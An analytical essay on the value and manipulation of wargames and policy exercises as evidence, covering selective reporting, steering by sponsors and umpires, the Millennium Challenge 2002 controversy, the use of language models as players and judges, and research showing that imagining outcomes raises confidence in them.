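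How much selective reporting matters depends on whether the official knows about it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the country needs the office, and the game finds it "needed" 80% of the time when it is and 30% of the time when it isn't. A single run, reported whatever the result, raises her accuracy from 70% to 73%. Now suppose the institute runs the game five times and sends her a favourable report if any run supports the office. She will almost certainly receive one if the country needs the office, and will receive one 83% of the time if it doesn't. If she knew this, a favourable report would raise her estimate only to about 34%, and she would turn the office down. If she thought the report described the only run, her estimate would rise to 53% and she would fund it. Under that mistaken belief, she would fund the office 88% of the time and be right only 42% of the time,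 compared with 70% if nobody had run an exercise.

Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people know what kind of evidence they are getting. A working group of military wargamers reached a similar view without the arithmetic. Its report, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), allowed that a game's usefulness can be negative. The group hypothesized that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that looks valid and leads the decision maker into poor decisions.

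The American command behind Millennium Challenge 2002 wanted the exercise to test three of its concepts for fighting wars. According to War on the Rocks, it had already tried them in smaller events, where independent analysts found problems so serious that they recommended scrapping all three. The command then got rid of those analysts and had its own staff produce more favorable assessments. This account comes from severe critics of the exercise, who don't give the command's side. If they are right, the senior officers who saw only the later assessments were like the official who reads about only one run in five.

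A decision maker who suspects hidden runs can still judge the results she is shown. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) analyses an advocate who can run tests in secret and suppress the bad results. If the tests are precise enough, the advocate can still persuade, but only by producing enough successes. If there is a limit on how many results the advocate can pass on, and it has too much at stake, it can't persuade at all. So one glowing report from an institute whose future depends on her office should probably not persuade her.

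### Sceptical officials and rival sponsors

Readers who know what an institute wants can discount its report. The official in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model does this perfectly, which keeps her from ending up worse off than without the exercise, but she ends up no better off either.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people don't discount selectively disclosed information enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants decided whether to disclose private information to others, who then had to act on what they knew. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they had repeated feedback. A ministry has higher stakes than a laboratory game, and its staff can ask awkward questions, but officials also get little feedback. RAND's *Getting the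 Most Out of Your Wargame* (2016) notes that some sponsors have seen only one or two games, and the official will rarely find out whether the country really needed the office.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also examine a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician's choice of policy. If both are fully rational, the lobbyist in their example does best by paying for either a completely revealing study or none. They contrast this with the common observation that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. They suggest that the intended readers may not be fully rational, that the lobbyists can't commit to honest reporting, or that real interests differ from those in the example. Either of the first two explanations would be a reason for concern for readers of exercise reports.

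Competition might help where scepticism doesn't. If one institute exaggerates the need for an office, another can run a fairer game. Wu and Ye tested this in the laboratory in *Competition in Persuasion*. With one sender, people behaved much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. The sender used a noisy test, and the receiver followed its recommendation. When two competing senders revealed their information publicly, one after the other, the receiver got more information overall, and the first sender relied less on the noisy test.

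Theory is less encouraging about competition in general. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that adding competitors can increase or reduce how much information comes out, depending on which tests each can run. That is an obstacle for policy exercises, because a rival needs money, a team and senior people willing to give up an afternoon. In the invented case, the existing agencies might pay for a game in which they cope well, but the taxpayers who would fund an unnecessary office won't organise a game of their own. Two institutes that share funders and regular players may also want the same conclusion, and the official could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

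### Exercises that don't move a probability

Many wargamers would object to the whole calculation. Few games end with a result like "needed" or "not needed", and nobody can say how often a tabletop about the theft of an AI model gives a false alarm. *Getting the Most Out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors to learn from games rather than try to prove things with them, partly because games about the future often concern weapons and opponents that do not yet exist. On this view, the official should leave the exercise with better questions, and whether her estimate of one proposition changes does not matter.

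Much of this is right. Good's theorem assumes that the decision maker has the same options after the experiment as before it. If a player in the theft game proposes the two-page agreement and the official had never thought of it, the exercise has given her a new option, which may be worth more to her than any change in her probabilities. The formula leaves out the value of new options. Exercises are plausibly better at producing such ideas than at testing them, and the calculation can't undermine a sponsor's claim if the claim is only that the exercise produced a new option.

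The objection doesn't help a sponsor who concludes that the country needs the office, because the official is then supposed to believe that proposition more than before. She can tell whether the exercise could help her decide, even without exact numbers, by asking which result would have changed her decision to fund or reject the office. If neither she nor the institute can name one, the exercise has no value for that choice, even if it was instructive in other ways.

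Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds with much less structure than a list of possible results. The decision-maker must regard the coming change in her opinion as learning, which requires that she can't predict which way her opinion will move on average. The institute can apply the same standard to itself. If it is confident that officials will leave the room more favourable to the office than they entered it, whatever the facts are, it is relying on something other than evidence to persuade them.

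### What to look for in the record

Outsiders who study a real exercise almost never have anybody's probabilities, and have to rely on documents. To show that an exercise changed a decision, they need four things:

1. a dated record of the decision owner's position before the exercise;
2. a dated change in that position after it;
3. a document that links the change to something in the exercise;
4. good reasons to reject the other explanations for the change.

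Among wargamers, the closest thing to this test is in a report by Downes-Martin and colleagues. They consider a game useful if stakeholders act on its information, with an observable effect on national security, and they count leading a decision maker to revise a position as one mark of a good game. The four requirements give someone who wasn't in the room a way to check claims that a game did these things.

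In the invented case, the first record might be a March draft budget without an emergency-response office, and the second a June version with one. The March draft matters because officials who have changed their minds often remember having leaned that way all along. The dates alone are weak evidence that the exercise caused the change, since many other things happen between March and June.

A document linking the exercise to the decision can be strong or weak evidence of influence. A June memo would be strong evidence if it showed the official's staff arguing for the office because players in April couldn't find anyone with the authority to order a shutdown, particularly if the new office then received that power. A line in the institute's annual report saying that its exercise "shaped" the budget is weak evidence, and so is the official's speech at the institute's anniversary dinner. The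 evidence is stronger if the decision contains a detail that came up in the exercise and nowhere else.

Ruling out other explanations takes the most work. A real theft might have made the news in May, a new minister might have arrived, or another agency might have made the same proposal in February. The official might also have accepted the invitation because she was already starting to favour the idea. Comparing her with officials in similar jobs who did not attend would help, although they may have been less interested to begin with.

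An exercise can pass all four parts of the test and still have been worthless to the decision-maker, as the prosecutor's example shows. Someone then has to examine the design and check for unreported runs. The design is also the only evidence when an open game informed her by confirming what she already planned to do, because her plan did not change.

Missing documents also make this harder to test. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found in 2023 that the Defense Department keeps information about its wargames in systems that don't share data, so even insiders can have trouble finding out what a past game concluded. A lack of public documents is therefore weak evidence that an exercise had no effect, especially if the exercise was classified. It is stronger evidence when the organisers publicly take credit for a decision, because they are usually well placed to ask the official for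 the memo.

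## How sponsors, designers and judges can steer a game

An outsider judging an exercise by its design needs to know where somebody could have steered it. Military wargamers are good guides because many of them have run games that went wrong and have written about it. The most systematic account, *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla et al., 2004), came from the US Naval War College and CNA, a research organisation that works largely for the US Navy. It divides a game into ten parts, from its objectives to its audience, and lists the ways each part can fail. Weuve and colleagues started by recalling failed games they knew, so their catalogue does not show how common each fault is.

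They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and they accept that winning support for a doctrine can be one of those objectives. A game that won support for a bad doctrine would therefore count as healthy, although they warn that a healthy game can still have "noxious side effects". Their list of faults is more useful than this definition. The question for each fault is whether it would have produced the sponsor's conclusion even if that conclusion were false.

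### The question and the scenario

A sponsor can steer a game before anyone has written a scenario, through the question it asks. If the institute in the invented case asks what a new emergency-response office should do in the first two days after a theft, the players will spend the afternoon working out how to run the office, even though the country may not need one. Sponsors often have unstated aims, and Weuve and colleagues advise designers to look out for those that a sponsor can't admit for political reasons.

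A game's question can also change without anyone intending it. Downes-Martin once listened to a sponsor's staff explain their boss's highest priority and refused to go on until he had met the boss, who flatly contradicted them. A game based on the staff's account would have been designed around a question the boss had not asked.

According to Weuve and colleagues, if playing to win breaks the game, that is a good sign that the designers settled the outcome in advance. In the theft game, a cybersecurity official might start by calling the cloud provider, which already has an arrangement with her agency. If the facilitator has to tell her that nobody picks up, the designers probably needed the existing agencies to fail.

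Scenarios can leave out realistic options, give players too little time to weigh them, or stop before the consequences arrive. If a game about a theft ends on the second day, it will show the benefits of sweeping emergency powers but few of the drawbacks, since the lawsuits and the harm from mistakenly disconnecting hospitals come later. Some limits are legitimate. A game meant to examine military options may leave diplomacy out, but its results then can't show that force works better than diplomacy.

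The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 went wrong in this way. In Rubel's account, war was imminent and the American side had to act very fast to avoid catastrophic losses. Under pressure from the game's directors, the small cell of experts playing the national leadership made quick, aggressive decisions, which let the players below it strike first and win a smashing victory. The verdict afterwards was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel thinks the leadership cell's play was so unrealistic that it invalidated any such verdict. The directors may simply have wanted the fighting to begin, without meaning to promote networked command.

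### The players and what they may do

In an essay that Weuve and colleagues include as an appendix, Rubel explains how a sponsor can keep control of a game's output. The sponsor's staff do the planning and evaluation beforehand, in controlled circumstances. In the "game" itself, hand-picked moderators lead hand-picked guests in discussing results that the staff have already arranged. The sponsor ends up with the guests' names on a conclusion they had little chance to change.

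Rubel doubts that anyone can fix this while large procurement programmes, organisational power and careers are at stake. The US military services routinely use computer simulations of campaigns to evaluate or justify the weapons they want to buy, so a bad result can threaten a budget. He proposed that the Defense Department or, failing that, Congress set up a kind of inspector general to observe and criticise major wargames.

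The choice of players can steer a game even when nobody chooses them dishonestly. People given roles well above their experience tend to fall back on the level of work they know. People also change their behaviour when an observer from their own agency is in the room, or when they know who will read the report. In the theft game, a deputy from an existing agency may not admit in front of her boss that the agency would not know what to do, and a consultant who hopes to work for the institute again may not say that the new office is a waste of money.

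Senior players can also steer a game. Downes-Martin calls the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor the "three witches" of war gaming, after *Macbeth*. He watched a team leader, a retired three-star officer, redesign a game while it was under way, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. Directors recruit senior players for their operational experience, but few are experts in game design. Downes-Martin cites research suggesting that senior people overestimate their control over events because they remember the situations they did control.

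Even well-chosen players can do only what the organisers permit. In military games, Blue is the home side, Red is the opponent, and a control team (often called the white cell) runs the event. Rubel notes that control sometimes forbids Red from making reasonable moves in order to shape the game. Red's players may then grow cynical and stop trying, and readers of the after-action report may mistake a team that gave up for a passive enemy.

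### Adjudication

The judge has the most direct power over the result, and Rubel distinguishes two kinds of assessment. In a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules and tables turn the players' moves into outcomes, and nobody can steer the result once play begins. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide the outcomes. They may need a particular situation to arise by a particular turn because the sponsor wants to examine it, so they work out a plausible way for the players' latest moves to have led there.

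Rubel doesn't regard this as cheating. It is most common in teaching, and freely assessed games can still reveal relationships or defects in a plan. But he says they can't show who would win. By the same reasoning, if the facilitator of the theft game rules that the shutdown failed in the second turn because she needs a crisis in the third, her ruling isn't evidence about whether shutdowns work.

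Fixed rules can hide a bias too. In the essay printed by Weuve and colleagues, Rubel recalls using a RAND simulation to judge moves in a large game between war colleges. Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the results. The staff investigated and found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure that dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. Rubel worried about what decisions people might have based on earlier runs. Umpires can also assume that a force has a capability nobody has demonstrated, which wargamers call a "hand wave". Unless somebody writes the assumption down, the executives who read the report will have no way to spot it.

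A famous story of an overruled judge comes from the Japanese navy's games before the battle of Midway in 1942. In the usual version, an umpire threw dice and ruled that American land-based bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, cut the hits to three, which left only the *Kaga* sunk. The *Kaga* then reappeared later in the games. In the real battle, Japan lost both ships and two more carriers.

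This version goes back mainly to *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, a postwar book by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Okumiya was the umpire, so he was in a position to know what happened, but he also had an interest in having been right. Historians have since found Fuchida unreliable on important parts of the battle. The episode probably happened roughly as they describe, but it is weaker proof of folly than it seems. Land-based bombers hit none of the Japanese carriers at Midway, so Ugaki's lower figure may have been the better estimate. The staff's dismissal of the carrier threat was the worse failure, because planes from American carriers did the damage.

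### The report

Whoever writes the after-action report can steer a game after it has ended. According to Weuve and colleagues, the writer can announce that "the game validated the concept", drop inconvenient findings, or let the quick first look that an impatient sponsor demanded become the only analysis. Rubel's essay suggests checking whether a report describes things that happened in the game, such as plans, losses and decisions, or only things that participants said. If it contains only remarks, the phrase "the game demonstrated" is false, because there were no events to demonstrate anything.

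Bias can also build up across games. A large military organisation once tried to combine the lessons of many wargames by giving more weight to results that recurred. Rubel objects that the system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and that organisers kept inviting the same ones. An expert with a fixed view would repeat it at each event until it looked like a robust finding. The risk is greater in AI policy, which draws on a much smaller pool of experts than the Pentagon does.

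### Steering that nobody intends

Much steering is probably accidental. Downes-Martin saw an officer from the game director's own chain of command and a member of the sponsor's staff change the design in the middle of a major game, over the director's objections. Because of the change, the sponsor lost information it badly wanted, and the results from before and after could not be compared. Someone steering the game on purpose would be unlikely to do this, and the two didn't understand the damage they were doing.

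Schedules also do a lot of damage. Rubel points out in his essay that a chess game can last as long as it needs to, but a military game has to end on a fixed day. When time runs short, the directors nearly always skip ahead. To do so, they have to assume decisions that the players never made, so from then on the game is partly the umpires' story. He thinks reports rarely, if ever, mention this.

Accidental errors may not cancel out, because the people who decide what to skip, whom to invite and which odd results to treat as mistakes usually work for the sponsor or hope to again. They will check a result more carefully if it embarrasses the sponsor than if it pleases it. A sponsor can therefore get the answer it wanted even when its staff are honest.

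Deliberate and accidental steering may look the same to an outsider examining a game's design, so the documentation is better evidence of intent. Downes-Martin tells directors to record in the report any change their superiors force on them, including its source and effect. An honest organiser can do this with little effort. Leaving out an intervention that decided the outcome is much harder to excuse as an accident.

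### Millennium Challenge 2002

Joint Forces Command, the American headquarters that developed ways for the military services to fight together, made nearly all of these mistakes in one exercise, which Congress had ordered. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account, drawing on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The command spent two years and $250 million on the exercise. From 24 July to 15 August 2002, 13,500 service members took part at nine sites with live forces and 17 with simulations. In a scenario set in 2007, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350 against a Red team of 90, which played the forces of a rogue commander in a Middle Eastern country.

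The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars in weeks rather than months. The concept relied on effects-based operations, which combine force with diplomatic, economic and informational pressure, and on operational net assessment, which treats the enemy as a whole system so that commanders can foresee the effects of their actions.

General Kernan, who headed the command, chose Paul Van Riper to lead Red. Van Riper was a retired Marine lieutenant general who openly doubted these ideas. On the eve of the exercise, Kernan said Red had "the ability to win here".

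In the command's exercise the year before, according to Zenko, control told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, though Blue's commander never knew where they were. Control had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations.

Blue opened the 2002 game with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that war was coming and decided to strike first. He had sent his most sensitive orders by courier and avoided radio, so Blue's eavesdropping equipment gave little warning. When the fleet was in range, Red fired missiles from the ground, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the ships. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper thought the attack took five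 or ten minutes.

Control refloated the fleet. Kernan told Zenko that he hadn't had much choice, because live troops were waiting in North Carolina and California to carry out a landing. The official ruling was less severe than the simulation's result. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, says that control counted only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and that it arrived at its figures by asking how many ships Blue needed to carry on.

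Van Riper's report grades each restriction on Red by its effect on the assessment. Blue's ships were allowed to sail into the Gulf before play began, and control refused Red's plans to mine the approaches and attack the ships on the way. Red could not start a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., though one version of the night rules let Blue's ground forces do so. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more interceptors at Red's ballistic missiles than it could have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

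On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red's air-defence units were to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and hit them. If that failed to clear a path, the exercise controllers would turn off any units that survived. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

Red also asked twice to use chemical weapons. The director refused, saying first that this didn't fit the Red general's character and a few days later that Blue's response would require a higher security classification than the exercise had. On 3 August, Blue's senior mentor took control of where Red's chemical weapons were. On 5 August, Blue lacked the strength to take four disputed islands, and control told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue couldn't find the Red general in the simulation, so control scripted his whereabouts each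 day until his planned death on 9 August.

Van Riper concluded that control had scripted the exercise to give Blue a rapid and decisive win, and that the result was settled by 31 July at the latest. He also concluded that the command could credibly present the event only as training. He later described it to Zenko as "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove".

At a press briefing a month after Millennium Challenge, Kernan replied that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said the experiment's purpose was to see how new headquarters and planning methods worked, and that Red was free to think but had never been free of constraints. Lasting chemical contamination on the landing zones would have made real troops wait, he said, but these troops couldn't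 wait because the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. He denied having preconceived anything, though he wished he hadn't used the words "free play".

He also had an explanation for the sinking. The live ships had to keep to training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match them, so ships that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon were in view of the shore. Operators had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, because these kept firing on civilian traffic.

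### What the two accounts prove

Kernan's explanation undermines the most popular lesson of the story, that a clever general with speedboats showed how easily the US Navy could lose a carrier. Van Riper's report addresses one flaw in the simulation, which was that Blue's missiles couldn't shoot down weapons launched from the air. A retired naval officer removed every hit from those weapons and found that Blue lost only one fewer ship. But that correction doesn't account for the fleet being within the horizon instead of beyond it.

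The refloating is also weak evidence of rigging, because an honest organiser with thousands of troops waiting would have done the same. The important question is whether the analysis kept the first result. Anderson, who was on the red team, and Dilegge write in War on the Rocks that the controllers restored the fleet several times and took capabilities away from Red each time. They say the controllers promised to note the earlier outcomes in the analysis and didn't. Zenko describes only one refloating, and Anderson and Dilegge are hostile to the exercise, so the number of resets remains uncertain.

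The schedule explains why Red had to leave the landings alone, but it doesn't explain what happened with the raid that Blue planned on a terrorist group. The Blue commander discussed the raid at length at a review on 1 August, where it was held up as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information for the raid had come directly from control, and staff later "reversed-engineered" the operation to tie it to the assessment database. If he is right, operational net assessment got credit for a success it hadn't produced. This charge is more serious than the refloating, but it rests on his word.

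U.S. Joint Forces Command eventually agreed with Van Riper's main complaint. Zenko quotes its 752-page final report, in which it conceded that it had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted" and that the scripting ensured Blue's victory. So Blue's victory was not evidence that the concepts worked. Yet the command still called the experiment the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date" in the report's opening summary. The public waited years for that report and even longer for Van Riper's. National Security Archive (2024) records that a researcher there requested Van Riper's report in 2013 and that the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later.

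Neither account proves that the command set out to deceive anyone, and some of the evidence points the other way. Kernan said at the briefing that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the two in which Van Riper had seen no benefit. Major General Cash, who ran the command's experiments, admitted that the net assessment had failed to warn Blue's staff of the first strike, although he had seen it coming himself. That failure, in an unscripted part of the game, was real evidence about a concept under test.

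Other officials were less careful, and Zenko reports that senior officers insisted to the press that all 11 major concepts had been validated. Van Riper also had an agenda, since he went in hoping to expose the concepts. His report is more credible than his interviews because in it he marks several restrictions as minor and reproduces the control team's messages. The documents support his account of what the control team did. His claim about why is plausible for some decisions but unproven for the exercise as a whole.

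### Language models as players and judges

Computer programs have helped to adjudicate games for decades. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also make the judgement calls left to a human umpire and play the ministers and generals. A 2026 position paper by Riedl and Matlin raises the problems of "decision laundering" and opaque adjudication. The first term fits a sponsor who builds a favoured policy into a game run by models and then presents it as the finding of a neutral machine.

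Weuve and colleagues had already warned, about older software, that models nobody understands make players suspicious and controllers too trusting. But when Rubel's air commanders complained, the staff could search until they found the figure of 25%. A language model's ruling can't be traced to a figure like that, because it depends on billions of learned numbers and on the exact wording of the model's instructions. The model can give a fluent reason for any ruling, but that reason may not be what produced it. Controllers may still trust the model more than they trusted a table.

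Whoever picks the model, writes its instructions and decides which strange rulings are errors then has the judge's power. If the institute tells a model to "reflect the real difficulty of coordinating across agencies", the shutdown in the theft game will go badly in run after run, and the after-action report will say that an AI system judged the moves.

Unlike a human umpire, a model is under no pressure to please a superior officer. Organisers can keep its instructions and every ruling, and can submit the same move two hundred times to see how often the shutdown succeeds, which would have been impossible with Ugaki. These advantages matter only if the organisers let outsiders see the records.

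A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argued that games played only by models are not wargaming, and the usual definitions, which require human players, support that view. The distinction matters because analysts learn from a wargame mainly by finding out why people decided as they did. Downes-Martin estimates that 90% of the data is in the players' heads. In a game between models, no official has hesitated and no executive has refused to share information. A sponsor who calls the result a wargame relies on the reputation of games in which people did those things.

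Running a scenario many times with AI models can expose its bias. Organisers usually play a wargame once, so they can't tell whether the result came from the scenario, the players or luck. Rubel notes that a hundred or a thousand repetitions would put freak results in perspective, and models make that practical. The institute could run the theft scenario 500 times with the existing agencies badly prepared and 500 times with them fully able to cope. If the models recommended a new office equally often in both versions, the scenario itself would probably be producing the recommendation. It would help to know this before forty people spend an afternoon on the game, and the test doesn't require anyone to believe that models behave like ministers.

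Organisers learn more from a bad result in this check than from a good one. Every run uses the same model, so if that model tends to favour new institutions, it will do so across a thousand runs, and the total will look like a consensus. Rubel's complaint that the same experts turn up at game after game applies even more strongly here. Using several models helps, but less than their number suggests if their training texts overlap heavily.

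The low cost of running games with models also helps a sponsor who wants to mislead. Reporting only the favourable runs was already misleading with five or ten human games, each of which needed a room and invited participants. With models, the institute can reword the scenario, run it a thousand times overnight and repeat this until the office wins, and there are no human participants from earlier versions who could complain.

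## Why taking part in an exercise changes minds

Human players often come out of an exercise thinking differently, which doesn't happen when language models play every role. In most groups in RAND's 1995 exercises on network attacks, players came to see the danger as more serious while they played. A sponsor can easily present such a shift as a finding, since experienced people went in doubtful and came out convinced. The shift's value as evidence depends on what convinced them and whether the same thing would have convinced them of something false.

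### Living the story

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, offer the explanation best known among wargamers, which is that players have to act in a story that a reader would only follow. They distinguish the "presented narrative", which the designers write, from the "constructed narrative", which the players make through their decisions and what they say to defend them. In the theft scenario, the designers write that a copy of the company's model is in foreign hands. The cybersecurity official then decides to wait six hours for confirmation before calling the White House, and she has to justify this to the table. If the thieves use those six hours, she is responsible for the delay, and she will remember it better than any briefing on the dangers of waiting.

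Perla and McGrady connect this to research on fiction. In the account they adopt, readers at first believe whatever they read, then more slowly sort out what is invented. Readers do less of this sorting when they won't have to act on the information. A player does have to act, and must also think as if the invented world were real to stay in role. Perla and McGrady therefore argue that players suspend disbelief twice, first when they enter the role and again when they use it to build the story.

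The evidence for this is thin. Perla and McGrady describe an experiment in which students read either a plain or a suspenseful account of how George Washington became the first president. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, though they all knew it. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much". The argument is also incomplete. If people check information harder when they may have to act on it, players ought to be more sceptical than readers. Perhaps players do check, but only whether a move makes sense within the story, not how likely the story was. That is a guess, though it fits what other researchers have found about imagined events.

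Perla and McGrady are enthusiasts for wargaming, but they say its power to change minds can also instil false beliefs. Their example is Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack held by two American research centres in June 2001. Former senior officials played, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the outbreak practically unstoppable. Perla and McGrady think this figure was wrong. Nunn later told Congress about "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said he had concluded from the game that the country was unprepared.

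The United States may have been unprepared for a smallpox attack. But the players' desperation in Dark Winter came partly from a transmission rate that the designers had picked, and they would have felt it just as strongly whether or not the rate was right. The designers knew the choice was serious, and later wrote that too low a rate might create false assumptions and too high a rate excessive concern. According to Perla and McGrady, other exercises went on to apply some of Dark Winter's assumptions to different germs.

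Their advice to designers also makes it harder to use games as evidence. They want games to explore events by their consequences rather than predict the future from relative probabilities, because living through consequences prepares leaders for a shock. This is sensible for training a future crisis manager, but an official deciding whether to fund an emergency-response office needs to know how likely a theft is. An afternoon spent playing through a theft feels the same whether the real chance is one in five or one in a thousand.

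### Levine against Schelling

In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued over the merits of crisis games in drafts they sent one another through RAND's internal mail, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on a political gaming blog. Levine thought the issues were still relevant when he had the exchange reprinted as Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), *Crisis games 27 years later*.

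According to A Horse of Peas (2007), Levine's first worry was that a game makes a plausible scenario seem probable. Players spend hours on one path, while the others remain abstract. He also complained of "ersatz history", scenarios far removed from present events, and "ersatz people", since players differ from the leaders they imitate. He thought these distortions spoiled games even as a source of hypotheses. Finally, he expected readers to mistake the results for evidence. If a result can be read as a confirmed policy conclusion, he wrote, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read".

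Schelling's defence of gaming was narrower than most defences today. In a 1987 essay that Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020) quotes at length, he grants that games motivate people and let them try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, but says neither benefit shows that ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same insights. He gives only one reason it couldn't, which he states as an impossibility theorem: nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", but an opponent can supply them.

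This works only if the opponent is separate. In the RAND exchange, Schelling defined a game as having at least two decision centres, neither of which knows the other's plans or has all of its information. That separation produces real misunderstandings. Suppose that in the theft game the company's team, on legal advice, words its first message to the government cautiously. The government's team takes the caution as a sign that the company isn't sure, and decides to wait. A single group round a table wouldn't make that mistake, because everyone would have heard the lawyer. Schelling also compared a designer to someone who has hidden a face in a drawing. The designer can't stop seeing the face, so he can learn how obvious it is to others only by showing them the picture.

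Schelling's argument therefore applies to fewer exercises than its popularity suggests. RAND's "Day After" exercises, for example, had no opposing team and so lacked the feature he cared about most. A tabletop exercise in which one group talks through a script may still raise points some members hadn't thought of, but a well-run meeting may do the same.

Even a proper two-sided game can't include events that nobody involved would think of. Perla and McGrady describe a "sanitary fantasy", in which designers and players leave out whatever would embarrass them. They doubt that a game about the Iraq war would have included the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which badly damaged the Arab world's view of the United States. A game about a theft, written with the help of AI companies, might similarly leave out an executive who hides the theft for a month.

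Jones answered the complaint about ersatz history by arguing that a game set three or four years ahead can start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, since old quarrels tend to persist. He claimed only that he could "think of worse procedures", such as refighting the last war. The reply works fairly well for his examples, Cyprus and the Middle East. It is weaker for AI, where the equipment is the subject of the game and changes fastest.

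Schelling and Levine were partly answering different questions. Schelling was right that a game can show people a possibility they would never have thought of. Levine was too severe in holding that a distorted scenario spoils even the hypotheses, because a hypothesis can be checked wherever it came from. But Schelling's argument doesn't show how likely the new possibility is, or which policy would deal with it best. Levine was right about that, and his objection is the one that matters when nobody checks the hypotheses afterwards.

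### What imagining an outcome does to belief

Psychologists later tested something close to Levine's first worry, though with students rather than strategists. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and others, participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They came to think the patient more likely to do it, even though they knew the event was hypothetical.

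*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews the studies of this kind and finds that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler's explanation is that, to do the task, people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it fits what they know. This assumption changes what information they look for and how they weigh evidence, and it leads them to neglect the alternatives. He argues that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Playing a minister in a crisis is such a task. In much later work on explanation, Tešić and Hahn still describe the finding as consistent.

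The same result has been found for elections. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) ran one experiment with 97 undergraduates before a presidential election and asked students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He wanted to show that imagining an event is enough to make it seem likelier, because it then comes to mind more easily.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, ran an experiment that also tested a remedy. They gave 307 psychology students files on two fire fighters, one successful and one not, with four answers each had given on a test of risk-taking. Two of each man's answers were risky and two were cautious, so the files showed no link between taking risks and doing well. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better fire fighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why there might be no link. Others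 explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group did maths problems. Everyone then rated the real relationship between risk-taking and success as a fire fighter from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 for no link, and estimated the correlation.

| What students explained | Average rating | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 8.24 | 0.32 |
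| Risk-takers do worse | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| There is no link | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Risk-takers do better | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Two of these in turn | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Students given identical files ended up on opposite sides of the neutral point, depending on which story they had been told to explain. They didn't notice that the task had made their judgement worse. Their confidence was about the same in every condition, so asking players how sure they are won't reveal the bias.

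Explaining a second possibility removed the effect, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. Hirt and Markman think it reminds people that the matter is less predictable than it looked, and their students did mention more possibilities when justifying their ratings. A later study in the same paper found that the remedy depends on whether people find the alternative plausible, so a token happy ending probably wouldn't help. The remedy only returned students to roughly where the control group was, and that group also wrongly believed in a link that the files didn't show.

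These were students earning course credit, and few of them cared about the subject. Officials know more and may hold firmer views, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The direction is probably the same, because an exercise has the features Koehler blames, and players experience them for hours in front of colleagues. The effect may also last, because Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which participants kept their extra confidence for a week. In the theft game, players spend the afternoon treating a botched response as a fact and working out why it happened. They should then believe more firmly that a real response would be botched, whether or not that is true.

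### What a changed mind is worth as evidence

Suppose the institute surveys its forty players before and after the theft game, and the number who support an emergency-response office rises from twelve to twenty-eight. The survey shows that the exercise persuades people. To judge whether the shift is also evidence that the country needs the office, the official has to ask how often players would shift this much if the country didn't need it.

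She again starts with a 30% probability that the country needs the office. Suppose a game like this produces a majority for the office 95% of the time when the country needs it and 85% of the time when it doesn't, because the scenario is gripping in either case. Learning that a majority formed should raise her probability to about 32%. Having forty players adds little evidence, since they all went through the same scenario. The survey would be much more informative if another group had played a version in which the existing agencies coped, and that group had not come to support the office.

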